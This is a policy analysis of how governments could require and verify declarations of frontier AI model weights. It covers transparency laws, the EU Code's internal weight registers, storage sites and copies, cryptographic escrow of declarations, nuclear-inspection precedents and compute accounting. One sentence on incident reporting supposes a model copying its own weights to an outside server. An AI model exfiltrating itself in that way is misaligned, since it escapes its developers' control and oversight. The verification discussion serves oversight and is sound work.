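California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers any developer that has completed even one training run above the threshold. The developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, so the older model that brought it under the law does not have to be reported.

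The public transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish a general safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights, but it does not list the models or the sites where the weights are stored.

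A separate duty covers unreleased models. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, normally every three months. The state can withhold these summaries from the public. The duty gives a government office regular information about internal models, and it is unclear whether the AI Act entitles the EU to the same. However, the state law does not require developers to name each internal model, so they could describe the risks of these models as a group.

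Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as such an incident if it leads to death or injury, so the office might learn of a model it had not known about, but only after someone had been harmed.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Like California's law, it deals mainly with safety plans and incidents rather than an inventory of weights.

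Illinois passed its own law in July 2026. According to Huxiu, it expressly regulates development and requires annual audits by an outside party. But its main disclosure duty, like California's, begins when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model. The audits could matter more than the disclosures for existing models, since an auditor may come across models the public doesn't know about. Zhang expects lawmakers to create a category of "quasi-providers", with duties that begin during training and testing.

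### Larkmoor's reports and the five answers

Suppose Larkmoor is a large company that operates in California, sells Lark-2 in the EU and offers a public chatbot based on it in China. It has until August 2027 to bring Lark-2 into compliance in the EU, and it files the chatbot in China. Lark-3's training compute makes Larkmoor a frontier developer in California. Larkmoor has not released Lark-3, so it publishes no transparency report on it, but it sends California a summary of the risks from using the model internally. It can argue that it has no obligations to the European Commission for Lark-3, and it has nothing to file for Lark-3 in China.

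Together, the three authorities would know that Lark-2 exists and that Larkmoor uses at least one frontier model internally. None would automatically receive a list of the 379 saved sets of weights or learn that the finished models are stored at two sites.

| | EU AI Act | Chinese service filings | 2023 US order (revoked) | California law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Placing a model on the market, though notice can come earlier | Offering the public a service that can influence opinion | Training, owning or possessing a powerful model, or having a large cluster | Training a frontier model, then deploying a new or modified one |
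| Are older models covered? | Yes, if they were on the market, with a deadline of August 2027 | Yes, if the service is public | In principle, but none was above the threshold | They bring a developer under the law but need no report of their own |
| What the developer files | Notice with evidence that the model meets the threshold; documentation on request | Service details, self-assessment and, for generative AI, a security file | Training plans, ownership and possession of weights, protection and test results | Transparency report, safety framework, incidents and summaries of internal risk |
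| Who sees it | The Commission; the public sees a list of models | The internet regulator; the public sees basic entries | The federal government | The public sees reports and frameworks; a state office sees the rest |
| Must the developer give storage sites? | No | No | Not expressly, though it had to describe physical protection | No |

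## Storage sites, copies and who may see the list

A rule could require Larkmoor to say where it keeps Lark-3, but storage locations are harder to declare than models. A developer may make and delete thousands of copies in a day, and an accurate list of where they are would be useful to a thief.

### From the training cluster to the user

During a large training run, the developer spreads the model across thousands of chips, because no single chip has enough memory to hold it. The training program regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to storage that is usually in the same building. To restart training from a checkpoint, the developer also needs the running averages that the program uses to adjust each weight. With a common training method, the weights and averages together can take 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights.

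The developer needs only the weights to run the finished model. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive no larger than a paperback. The file reaches another site in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

The developer normally keeps one copy in an archive and another at a second site in case of fire. Researchers load more copies for tests and further training. If the developer sells the model through a cloud company, some copies may run on that company's machines. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through its Bedrock service. Outside testers usually send questions over the network and never hold the weights, but some tests require access to the model's internal calculations. The developer can provide that access on its own computers or give the testers a copy.

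Customers may have copies too. In January 2024 a compressed version of an older Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. A declaration that covered only Mistral's own machines would have left out that customer's copy.

Most copies of a popular model are on the machines that serve users. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, a group of 16 has 1.28 terabytes, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each and about 280 gigabytes of data from users' conversations. A developer with 100,000 such chips serving users in groups of 16 therefore has

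100,000 / 16 = 6,250 copies

If it compressed the weights to half a byte each and spread each copy over eight chips, the same chips would hold 12,500 copies. The count depends heavily on such engineering choices, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of risk.

A rule would also have to cover copies stored in pieces. A developer could split an archived file between three sites so that none held a complete copy. The simplest solution is to require the developer to list every site that holds any part of the weights. An encrypted copy is useless without the key, so the developer should also state who holds the keys. Destroying every copy of a key makes all the files encrypted with it unreadable, including any the developer has lost track of.

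### Three meanings of "location"

"Location" could mean each device that holds the weights, each site, or each organisation with custody of them. A list of devices goes out of date fastest. Suppose the developer with 6,250 copies moves a third of its serving chips to other work every night, when fewer people use the model. It would remove about 2,080 copies each evening and load as many new ones each morning, perhaps on different machines, or about 29,000 changes a week. The developer's software can keep up because it has to track which machines are available to answer questions, but a list sent to a regulator on Monday would be out of date that night.

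A list of sites needs updating only when the developer starts or stops using a data centre, so it may stay accurate for months. It is less reliable for rented machines, because the cloud company may move work between buildings and tell its customer only the region.

A list of organisations changes when the developer signs or ends a contract with a cloud company, a tester or a customer that holds the weights. It stays accurate longest, but it needs a separate end date for each organisation. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Bedrock's dates for retiring a model may differ from the developer's, so a developer could list a model as retired while a cloud partner is still running it.

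Suppose Larkmoor runs half of its servers at its two storage sites and rents the rest in one cloud company's data centre.

| What Larkmoor lists | Entries | What makes the list out of date | Main use for a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each device | Up to 513 | Restarting or reassigning a server | Checking the machines during an inspection |
| Each site | 3 | Starting or leaving a data centre | Choosing where to inspect |
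| Each organisation | 2 | Signing or ending a contract | Questioning each holder separately |

The list of organisations is the best choice for a regular filing, because the regulator can ask Larkmoor and the cloud company the same questions and compare their answers. The list of devices is more useful inside Larkmoor, where an inspector can compare it with the machines on the same day.

### The EU Code's internal register

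The final safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, already commits signatories to keeping a "secure internal registry" of all devices and locations where they store unreleased weights. The commitment lasts until anyone can download the weights or the company has securely deleted them, so it covers models that customers can use only as a service.

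The register's stated aim is accountability for every stored copy. A company may replace it with another measure that achieves the same aim, if it justifies the change to the AI Office. The Code has separate measures for weights in memory and in use, so it is unclear whether the register must include the thousands of copies loaded on serving machines. Companies also commit to encrypting stored weights and setting up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage.

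The company keeps the register private, and its report to the AI Office can describe its security measures without giving addresses. The AI Office may ask for evidence that a company follows the Code. It could presumably also ask to see the register, which it would have to keep confidential.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asked for "a registry" without calling it secure or internal. It also set a target of protecting 100 per cent of the copies and versions of unreleased weights. In a joint paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of developers asked the drafters to delete the whole measure on stored weights. They argued that the law already protected weights as intellectual property and that the draft was too specific, for example in requiring dedicated storage devices. They warned that disclosing where weights are stored could have "serious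 cyber/physical security implications". The paper does not list its signatories, but Google's German subsidiary sent it to a federal ministry in February 2025, according to the company's entry in the German lobbying register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

Microsoft took a milder position in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, calling the rules for stored weights overly prescriptive and asking for measures based on risks and results. Its five-page comments on the next version, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (April 2025), don't mention the storage of weights.

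The draft measure did not tell companies to send the registry to anyone, so the developers' warning about disclosure went beyond what it required. The words "secure internal" in the final text remove most of the doubt about whether companies had to share the registry. The warning applies much better to a baseline declaration that includes storage sites, because a company would hand over that list.

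The same developers called deep access for outside testers a "red line" and wanted testers to use only the kind of interface customers use. This would keep testers off the list of organisations with custody, but it would rule out some of the most informative tests. Testers could run those tests on the developer's own machines without taking a copy of the weights.

The Code also requires a company to report to the AI Office when a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights (copying them out of a system without permission). The first report is due within five days of the company learning, or reasonably suspecting, that the model was involved. It covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days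 of resolving the incident.

This clearly applies to a model that copies its own weights to an outside server. The wording fits less well if a burglar steals a disk, since the model has done nothing, but the explicit mention of exfiltrated weights suggests that the drafters meant to include theft. In either case, the five days start only when the company finds out, which may take months if the thief only copied a file. The company is more likely to notice if its register lists the devices that are supposed to hold the weights, because a copy anywhere else is then a warning sign.

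### Export controls and retired models

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. The main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

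Under that rule, Larkmoor would probably have needed a licence to let a Brazilian cloud company hold Lark-3, and it would have had to know which country each copy was in. But the government would have learned only about copies that crossed a border, so Larkmoor could have kept any number in its home country without telling anyone. The rule would not have covered Lark-2, which was below the threshold.

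In June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all users, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. The order restricted who could use the models, so the company could comply without moving or deleting any copies. The government did not need a list of storage sites for this order, but it would need one to check that a company had deleted a model.

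Preservation promises such as Anthropic's make deletion less likely. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi points out that the promise protects the models only as long as the company survives, and suggests that Anthropic also arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes. A declaration could include that successor's name. Otherwise, if a developer went bankrupt, a regulator might have to ask the liquidator to find out who had bought the weights.

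A retired model may still be running. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that all paying subscribers can still use the retired Opus 3 in the company's app, and developers can request access for their own software. A declaration should therefore state separately whether a model is on general sale, whether anyone still runs it, and whether its weights still exist.

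Archived copies are easier to lose track of than copies in use, because nobody may open an archived file for years, whereas customers quickly notice if a serving machine fails. Albania lost track of its chemical weapons, and a developer could avoid doing the same with its archive by checking each copy against its hash once a year and recording the result.

### When anyone can have a copy

For an open-weight model, a developer can complete every part of an entry except the list of copies. Larkmoor can give Lark-1's name, training compute, hash and publication date, and the site where it published the weights. Download counts don't show how many copies other people hold, because an automated system may download the same file hundreds of times and a person may share one download with a thousand others.

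Listing Larkmoor's own copies of Lark-1 would serve little purpose, since a thief could download the model. The entry could instead record that the weights are public and the date they became so. A verifier who later found Lark-1 on another company's servers could then see from the entry why the company had it.

A model can also move into this category by accident. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could have made an accurate list of the organisations with custody before the leak, but not afterwards. A leaked model's entry should therefore record the date of the leak and keep the earlier list, which investigators could use to look for the source.

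Under the Code of Practice, a company need not apply the security commitment, including the register, to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4 is almost certainly weaker than the best open-weight models of late 2026, so OpenAI could apparently leave it out. The exemption is sensible for security, because few people would steal a model when they could download a better one. But the Code's registers may therefore omit many of the older models that a baseline declaration would include.

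### What a thief could do with the list

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need substations, planning permission and a lot of land, and satellites can photograph them. A foreign intelligence agency would therefore learn relatively little from a list of serving sites, though it might find out which model each building held. The addresses of small archives, testers and customers with copies would be much more useful to it. If one of ten sites has poor security, a thief who picks at random has a one-in-ten chance of choosing it first, but a thief with a full list and a description of each site's defences can go straight to it.

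To sabotage a model by wiping it out, an attacker would have to destroy every copy, which is hopeless with 6,250 copies but more realistic with Lark-3's 12. A complete list would show the attacker whether this was possible and where to begin. A regulator that collected such lists from every developer would also become an attractive target. Governments do lose sensitive records. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people.

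Giving different people different parts of the declaration could reduce the danger. The public could see that a model exists, the regulator could see which organisations hold it and at how many sites, and inspectors could read the addresses at the developer's office without taking them away. A hacker who broke into the regulator's computers would find no addresses. But the regulator would have to send somebody to the developer's office to compare the addresses with other records, such as a cloud company's customer list, so it could not do this routinely.

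Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the Technical Secretariat may ask only for the information it needs and must limit access to staff who need it for their work. As far as verification allows, it must store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility. Staff sign secrecy agreements, and a commission can settle disputes over leaks. These rules helped states accept inspections of commercial chemical plants, and AI developers have similar worries about trade secrets.

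They are less reassuring about storage sites. Under the same annex, the Secretariat routinely passes states' declarations on to the other members so that they can judge each other's compliance. A similar rule for AI would give the United States and China each other's lists. That is easier to accept for weapons awaiting destruction than for models in daily use. The OPCW itself was also a target in April 2018, when the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers near its headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network.

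Each government could instead keep the list for its own developers and give an international body only a summary. Foreign governments would then not see the addresses, but they would also have no way to check the summary. The arrangement would be awkward for companies that operate in several countries. If Larkmoor were American and rented servers in Germany, both governments would have a reason to ask about the servers. The Code of Practice already allows for such conflicts by letting a company redact its report to the AI Office where national security law requires it.

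### Fixing an entry now and revealing it later

Cryptography can commit a developer to a list before anyone else sees it. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed such a scheme for North Korea's nuclear programme in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). The United States wanted a full declaration at the start of negotiations, but North Korea feared it would become a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would write the whole declaration but hand over only a hash of it. It would then reveal one site at a time as the talks advanced, and could not change an entry without the other side noticing. An earlier paper, *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017), explored the idea for counting warheads.

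Larkmoor could use the same method for Lark-3:

1. The regulator sends Larkmoor a new random number. By including it, Larkmoor will show that it wrote the entry after that day.
2. Larkmoor writes the sensitive part of the entry, with the addresses of the two storage sites, the number of copies at each and the names of those who hold the keys. It adds a secret random number and computes a hash of the whole text.
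3. It writes the less sensitive part, with the model's name, the training dates and the hash of the weights. It adds the regulator's number, a second secret number and the hash from step 2, and then hashes this text as well. The result is the hash for the entry.
4. It does the same for Lark-1, for the Lark-2 family and for a blank fourth entry. It hashes the first two results together, then the hashes for Lark-3 and the blank entry, and finally hashes those two results into one.

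Larkmoor files only the final 64-character hash. If the regulator later asks about Lark-3, Larkmoor sends the less sensitive text, the hash of the blank entry and the combined hash for Lark-1 and Lark-2. The regulator repeats the calculation. If the result matches the hash Larkmoor filed, the regulator knows the text has not changed since the filing, and it has learned nothing about the other models. Just before an inspection, Larkmoor also sends the sensitive text, and the regulator checks it against the hash from step 2.

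The secret numbers matter because storage sites are easy to guess. If there are 1,000 plausible data centres, there are 499,500 possible pairs. Even with 1,000 variations of the other details for each pair, an ordinary computer could try every combination within minutes and find the one that gives the right hash. Including a long random number in the text makes guessing infeasible. Larkmoor must keep these numbers safe because it cannot open the entry without them. A rule would have to treat failure to open an entry as a violation, because otherwise a developer with something to hide could claim to have lost the numbers.

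The order in which a developer opens its entries also matters. Philippe and colleagues note that the other side would gain more confidence by choosing sites at random, but that North Korea might prefer to begin with the least sensitive ones. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, proposes using public random number generators to choose which missile silos a state should show to be empty. If an AI developer declared 20 sites and lied about four of them, a regulator that opened and inspected five at random would have about a 72 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry.

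Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, use zero-knowledge proofs, which let somebody prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. With a similar method, Larkmoor could prove that its hidden list contained no more than five sites, or that all of them were in the United States. The proof would apply only to the list's contents, so somebody would still have to check that the list was true.

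The scheme for North Korea also has a way to test a suspicion. It divides the country into a grid of 151,200 points, most of them empty, and gives each point its own entry. If the United States suspected a place, North Korea could open that one entry to show whether it had declared a site there. If it had not, a special inspection would follow. A regulator could do the same with a list of data centres if somebody reported that Larkmoor kept weights at one of them. This works only for places that somebody already suspects, so searching for unreported copies requires other methods.

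Movement is a bigger problem for AI weights than for nuclear weapons. Philippe and colleagues assume that North Korea would agree not to move weapons between sites, and that satellites could watch for traffic. Larkmoor can send Lark-3 to another building in minutes, and a satellite would see nothing. An opened entry therefore proves only what Larkmoor said about its storage on the filing date. Regular filings would help, and Philippe and colleagues suggest including the previous hash in each new filing so that nobody can later change the earlier record. Larkmoor could file a new hash every three months, together with the names of the two organisations that hold its weights, and keep the addresses in its own register until an inspector asked for them.

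## How completeness could be tested

The hash that Larkmoor files can show that Larkmoor has not changed its list since filing, but not that the list included every model. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. An inspector can test correctness by checking the entries, but testing completeness requires information from outside the list, such as how much a factory could have produced or how much computation a company's chips could have done. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had to look for such information in South Africa and North Korea in the early 1990s.

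### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, then took them apart before it signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA on 16 September 1991. It melted down the highly enriched uranium from the weapons, returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and declared it to the IAEA that October. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the declaration did not mention the weapons.

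The inspectors had to find out whether South Africa had made more enriched uranium than it declared. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), one method was to add up the uranium-235 entering and leaving the enrichment plants. Enrichment concentrates this isotope, which weapons depend on, in a small part of the uranium and depletes the rest, but the total amount of the isotope stays the same.

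Suppose a plant took in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235, and produced 5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The product would contain 4.5 kilograms of uranium-235, so the remaining 995 kilograms should contain 2.6 kilograms, or 0.26 per cent. If inspectors measured 0.24 per cent, about 0.2 kilograms of uranium-235 would be unaccounted for, and they would have to decide whether the cause was a poor measurement or an undeclared product.

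The balances for both South African enrichment plants showed apparent discrepancies. At the older pilot plant, which had made the highly enriched uranium, managers had not measured the depleted uranium carefully because it was worth little. The inspectors also examined operating records, including the plant's feed, output, shutdowns and electricity use. They checked these at random and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. The rules required South Africa to keep such records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. In a recollection published by PNNL, a US government laboratory, an inspector says they could assess completeness only because South Africa had kept 15 years of records.

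In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk revealed the country's nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors had visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests in the 1970s, and found no evidence of testing.

Their conclusion about the uranium held up better. After four more visits and a review of many thousands of records, the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have made was consistent with the amount declared. Some gaps remained because nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, and South Africa had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents. Until 2010, the IAEA did not include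 South Africa among the states where it saw no sign of undeclared nuclear material.

Physical samples contradicted North Korea's declaration of its plutonium. On 4 May 1992 the government declared a small amount, which it said it had extracted from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the extraction. The isotopes in both depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same operation should match. The samples did not match, and the analysis pointed to several operations instead of one.

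In a briefing to the UN Security Council, IAEA director general Hans Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match" (IAEA, 1993). He said that some plutonium was probably undeclared, but that the analysis could not determine whether it amounted to grams or kilograms.

Satellite pictures suggested where the missing waste might be. One showed a building with a hidden lower floor, and another showed a site that North Korea was covering with earth and trees. North Korea said both sites were military and refused to let inspectors take samples. In March 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its inspection agreement. The inspectors had noticed the first inconsistencies within three months of the declaration, but without access they could not find out what was missing.

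Blix also explained that the inspectors were looking for waste because a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but extracting each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Model weights are similar. Lark-3 fits on a disk, but training it took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a verifier is more likely to find evidence of the training than the file itself.

Unlike nuclear waste, a chip keeps no trace of the work it did two years ago, so the verifier depends on records, as the inspectors did in South Africa. A declared model is the closest thing to a physical sample. If Larkmoor declared a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performed as well as Lark-3, the compute figure might be false, or a larger, undeclared model might have generated its training text. Better training methods could also explain the performance, so the result would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove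 that the declaration was false or incomplete.

### Compute accounting step by step

Compute accounting means comparing the computation that a company's chips could have done with the computation it has declared. Two reports on agreements between states describe the method in detail. One is by Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND. The other is by Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The verifier would:

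1. find the chips that the company owned or rented
2. estimate how much computation they could have done
3. subtract the work that the company has declared
4. investigate the remainder.

Scher and Thiergart recommend finding the chips by tracking them from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, whereas a hidden data centre can look like any other industrial building, and a developer can spread a training run over several sites. Owners would register their chips, and inspectors would count a random sample. Scher and Thiergart rate both measures as highly feasible within a year, given the political will. But millions of AI chips were already in use by 2024, and nobody had tracked them centrally. For those chips, the verifier would have to start from sales records and the owners' statements.

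The second step is less certain because chips rarely run at full speed. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Baker and colleagues estimate that chips reach anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their peak speed, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it. The verifier could count the hours when chips were active and assume that they ran efficiently, or estimate operations from the power they drew. It could also check whether the way power use changed over time fits the declared work.

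For the third step, the verifier can convert each declared training run into chip-hours:

chip-hours = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × share of peak reached)

An H100 can perform 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at peak. If Larkmoor trained Lark-3 at 50 per cent of peak, it needed about 67 million chip-hours. At 30 per cent, roughly the rate for Olmo 3, it needed 112 million. A verifier that assumed 50 per cent when the true figure was 30 would be left with 45 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for another 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. Larkmoor would then appear to have hidden a large model, even though it had only used its chips less efficiently than the verifier assumed.

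Baker and colleagues still recommend assuming high efficiency, because assuming low efficiency would let a company hide work. The verifier could avoid false alarms by helping the company run its chips more efficiently, but that wouldn't help with a training run from 2024. For old runs, Larkmoor would need logs showing how fast the training actually went.

The company also has to account for everything else its chips did, including serving users, running experiments and starting training runs it later abandoned. Any computation left unexplained could come from many forgotten experiments, so it doesn't prove that the company has an undeclared model. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then open a focused investigation, and only later demand more intrusive checks or impose partial penalties.

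### The margin of error and the threshold

Suppose that a company ran 100,000 H100 chips for a year at 40 per cent of peak speed. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the chips performed

100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A verifier whose estimate is off by 5 per cent could miss about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is enough to train six undeclared models with 10²⁵ FLOP each, but not enough to train one with 10²⁶. With ten times as many chips, the same percentage error could cause the verifier to miss ten times as much training.

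| | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a year | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Amount within a 5 per cent error | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Undeclared models of 10²⁴ FLOP that would fit | 60 | 600 |
| Undeclared models of 10²⁵ FLOP that would fit | 6 | 60 |
| Undeclared models of 10²⁶ FLOP that would fit | 0 | 6 |
| Error at which one model of 10²⁵ FLOP would fit | 0.8 per cent | 0.08 per cent |
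| Error at which one model of 10²⁶ FLOP would fit | 8 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

Compute accounting therefore suits a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP much better than one of 10²⁵, at least for large companies. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, says the company used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so the higher threshold would exclude them. A regulator could still require developers to declare models above 10²⁵, since it has other ways to check and can punish a false statement whenever it discovers one. But it should not present compute accounting as proof that developers have declared every such model.

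Allowing large errors in declared figures makes the problem worse. For Lark-3, the 30 per cent error that the European Commission allows comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Larkmoor overstated Lark-3's training compute by that much, it could hide the chip-hours it had used to train three other models, each above 10²⁵ FLOP. A baseline that relied on compute accounting would need more accurate figures for the largest runs than the law now requires.

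The method is more convincing when it shows that a company had too few chips to train a large model. Even 1,500 H100s running nonstop for a year at their 8-bit peak would perform only 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier that knew a company had never owned or rented more chips than that could rule out a model of 10²⁶ FLOP trained within a year, without examining any of the company's declared work.

Every step is weaker for the years before monitoring began. No verifier had sensors on the chips, so the efficiency figures come from whatever logs the company kept. Owners have sold, moved or scrapped some of the chips, and companies may have deleted the records of what they served to users. But companies also had far fewer chips. At 40 per cent of peak, 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so a 50 per cent error could hide six models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each. A 5 per cent error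 could hide the same number if the company had 100,000 chips. Poor records from 2023 may therefore be as useful for testing completeness as good records from 2026.

### Monitoring equipment and six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use
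- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work.

Each layer could in principle cover the whole task, from checking declared work to finding hidden chips. But the weakest part of a layer matters most, because a company with something to hide would choose the gap where it was least likely to be caught. Perfect sensors on every known chip would not help if nobody was looking for unregistered ones.

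The three technical layers were not ready in 2025. Baker and colleagues expected that year that a determined state could get round them until researchers had made substantial progress. Security features built into chips have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's features in 2024. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Devices outside the chips could be added to existing machines, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips before these devices could read all the data passing between them.

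*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, openly designed processor. This processor could certify that nobody had trained a model above a given threshold on a particular set of chips, and could encrypt weights so that only approved chips could use them. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take a year or two to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

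This equipment would record only what happened after it was installed, so it could not show what a company trained in 2024. It could still expose an old omission later. Once a company's chips are monitored, each new model should have a recorded training run. If Larkmoor began serving a model without one, either the model was older than the monitoring or Larkmoor had trained it on chips outside the system. In both cases, the verifier would have evidence of something Larkmoor had not declared.

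### Records, re-running, outputs and storage

Other tests could fill some of the gaps in compute accounting. The table shows what each one could reveal.

| Test | Undeclared model | Undeclared copy | False entry | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, power and training records | Yes, if the training run was large | Rarely | Yes | Usable where records survive |
| Re-running part of declared training | No, but it supports compute accounting | No | Yes | Tested on small models |
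| Matching outputs to declared models | Yes, if the model serves users | No, since copies give the same answers | Yes | Partly ready |
| Inspecting declared storage | Only at the sites inspected | Only at the sites inspected | Yes | Usable now |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, if somebody who knows speaks | Yes | Usable now |
| Intelligence | Yes | Occasionally | Yes | Available to some states |

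Chip makers, cloud companies, utilities and banks keep records that the developer does not control. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at 40 per cent of peak takes about 70 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the server and cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses about 98 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That is only 8 per cent of what 100,000 such chips would use in a year, and an electricity bill does not show what the chips were used for. Yearly totals are therefore no more precise than compute accounting.

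Hourly meter readings are more useful when the verifier can compare them with the log of the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips. If the meters showed thousands of busy chips for six weeks and the log showed no large job, the verifier would know which weeks to ask about. Similarly, the IAEA closely studied the periods when South Africa's production fluctuated. Baker and colleagues also suggest auditing company finances and checking whether claims are plausible. For example, a verifier would question an AI company that said it had used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

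These tests need little new technology, but they depend on records that a company may routinely delete. South Africa's records survived only by luck. A regulator could therefore order developers to keep training logs, scheduler records and power bills as soon as it starts to consider a baseline, even if it has not yet settled the threshold.

Re-running part of a declared training run shows whether its entry in the declaration is true. It cannot reveal an undeclared model, but it makes compute accounting more reliable by limiting how far a company can inflate its declared work. In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues reported on 2,700 training runs of the small networks described earlier. When they fabricated records by reusing genuine statistics, none of their statistical tests distinguished the result from an honest run. Only repeating parts of the training exposed the fabrication. This check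 requires hashes published during training, which few developers are likely to have for their 2024 models, so plausible-looking logs are weak evidence.

Some checks work on old checkpoints without such preparation. Baker and colleagues point out that a model tends to memorize the data it saw most recently, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the text used in training just before it was saved. Performance should also improve from one checkpoint to the next at roughly the usual rate. By 2025, researchers had done only limited testing of these checks. Rival states would also need a computing cluster they both trusted before either would hand over its training code. A national regulator could more easily supervise the checks on the developer's own machines.

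To check a model that serves users, a verifier could put a random sample of logged questions to the declared model and compare its answers with those in the log. If an undeclared model had produced 1 per cent of the logged answers, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. The comparison works best if the declared model gives exactly the same answer when a question is repeated, but often it does not. Answers can change because of random choices in the program, rounding, or the other questions the chips were processing at the time. Baker and colleagues propose a fix for each of these causes, such as recording the random seed and re-running the whole group of questions together, and conclude that exact repetition seems feasible.

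They estimate that storing the questions and answers would add about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model. Privacy is the greater difficulty, and one of their solutions is to keep the data for only a few days. That would be enough to check what a company is serving now, but not what it served in 2024. Outsiders can sometimes identify a model without the logs, as Xi did in August 2026 by linking the anonymous Ox Alpha to a known line of models. None of these methods can find a model stored unused in an archive.

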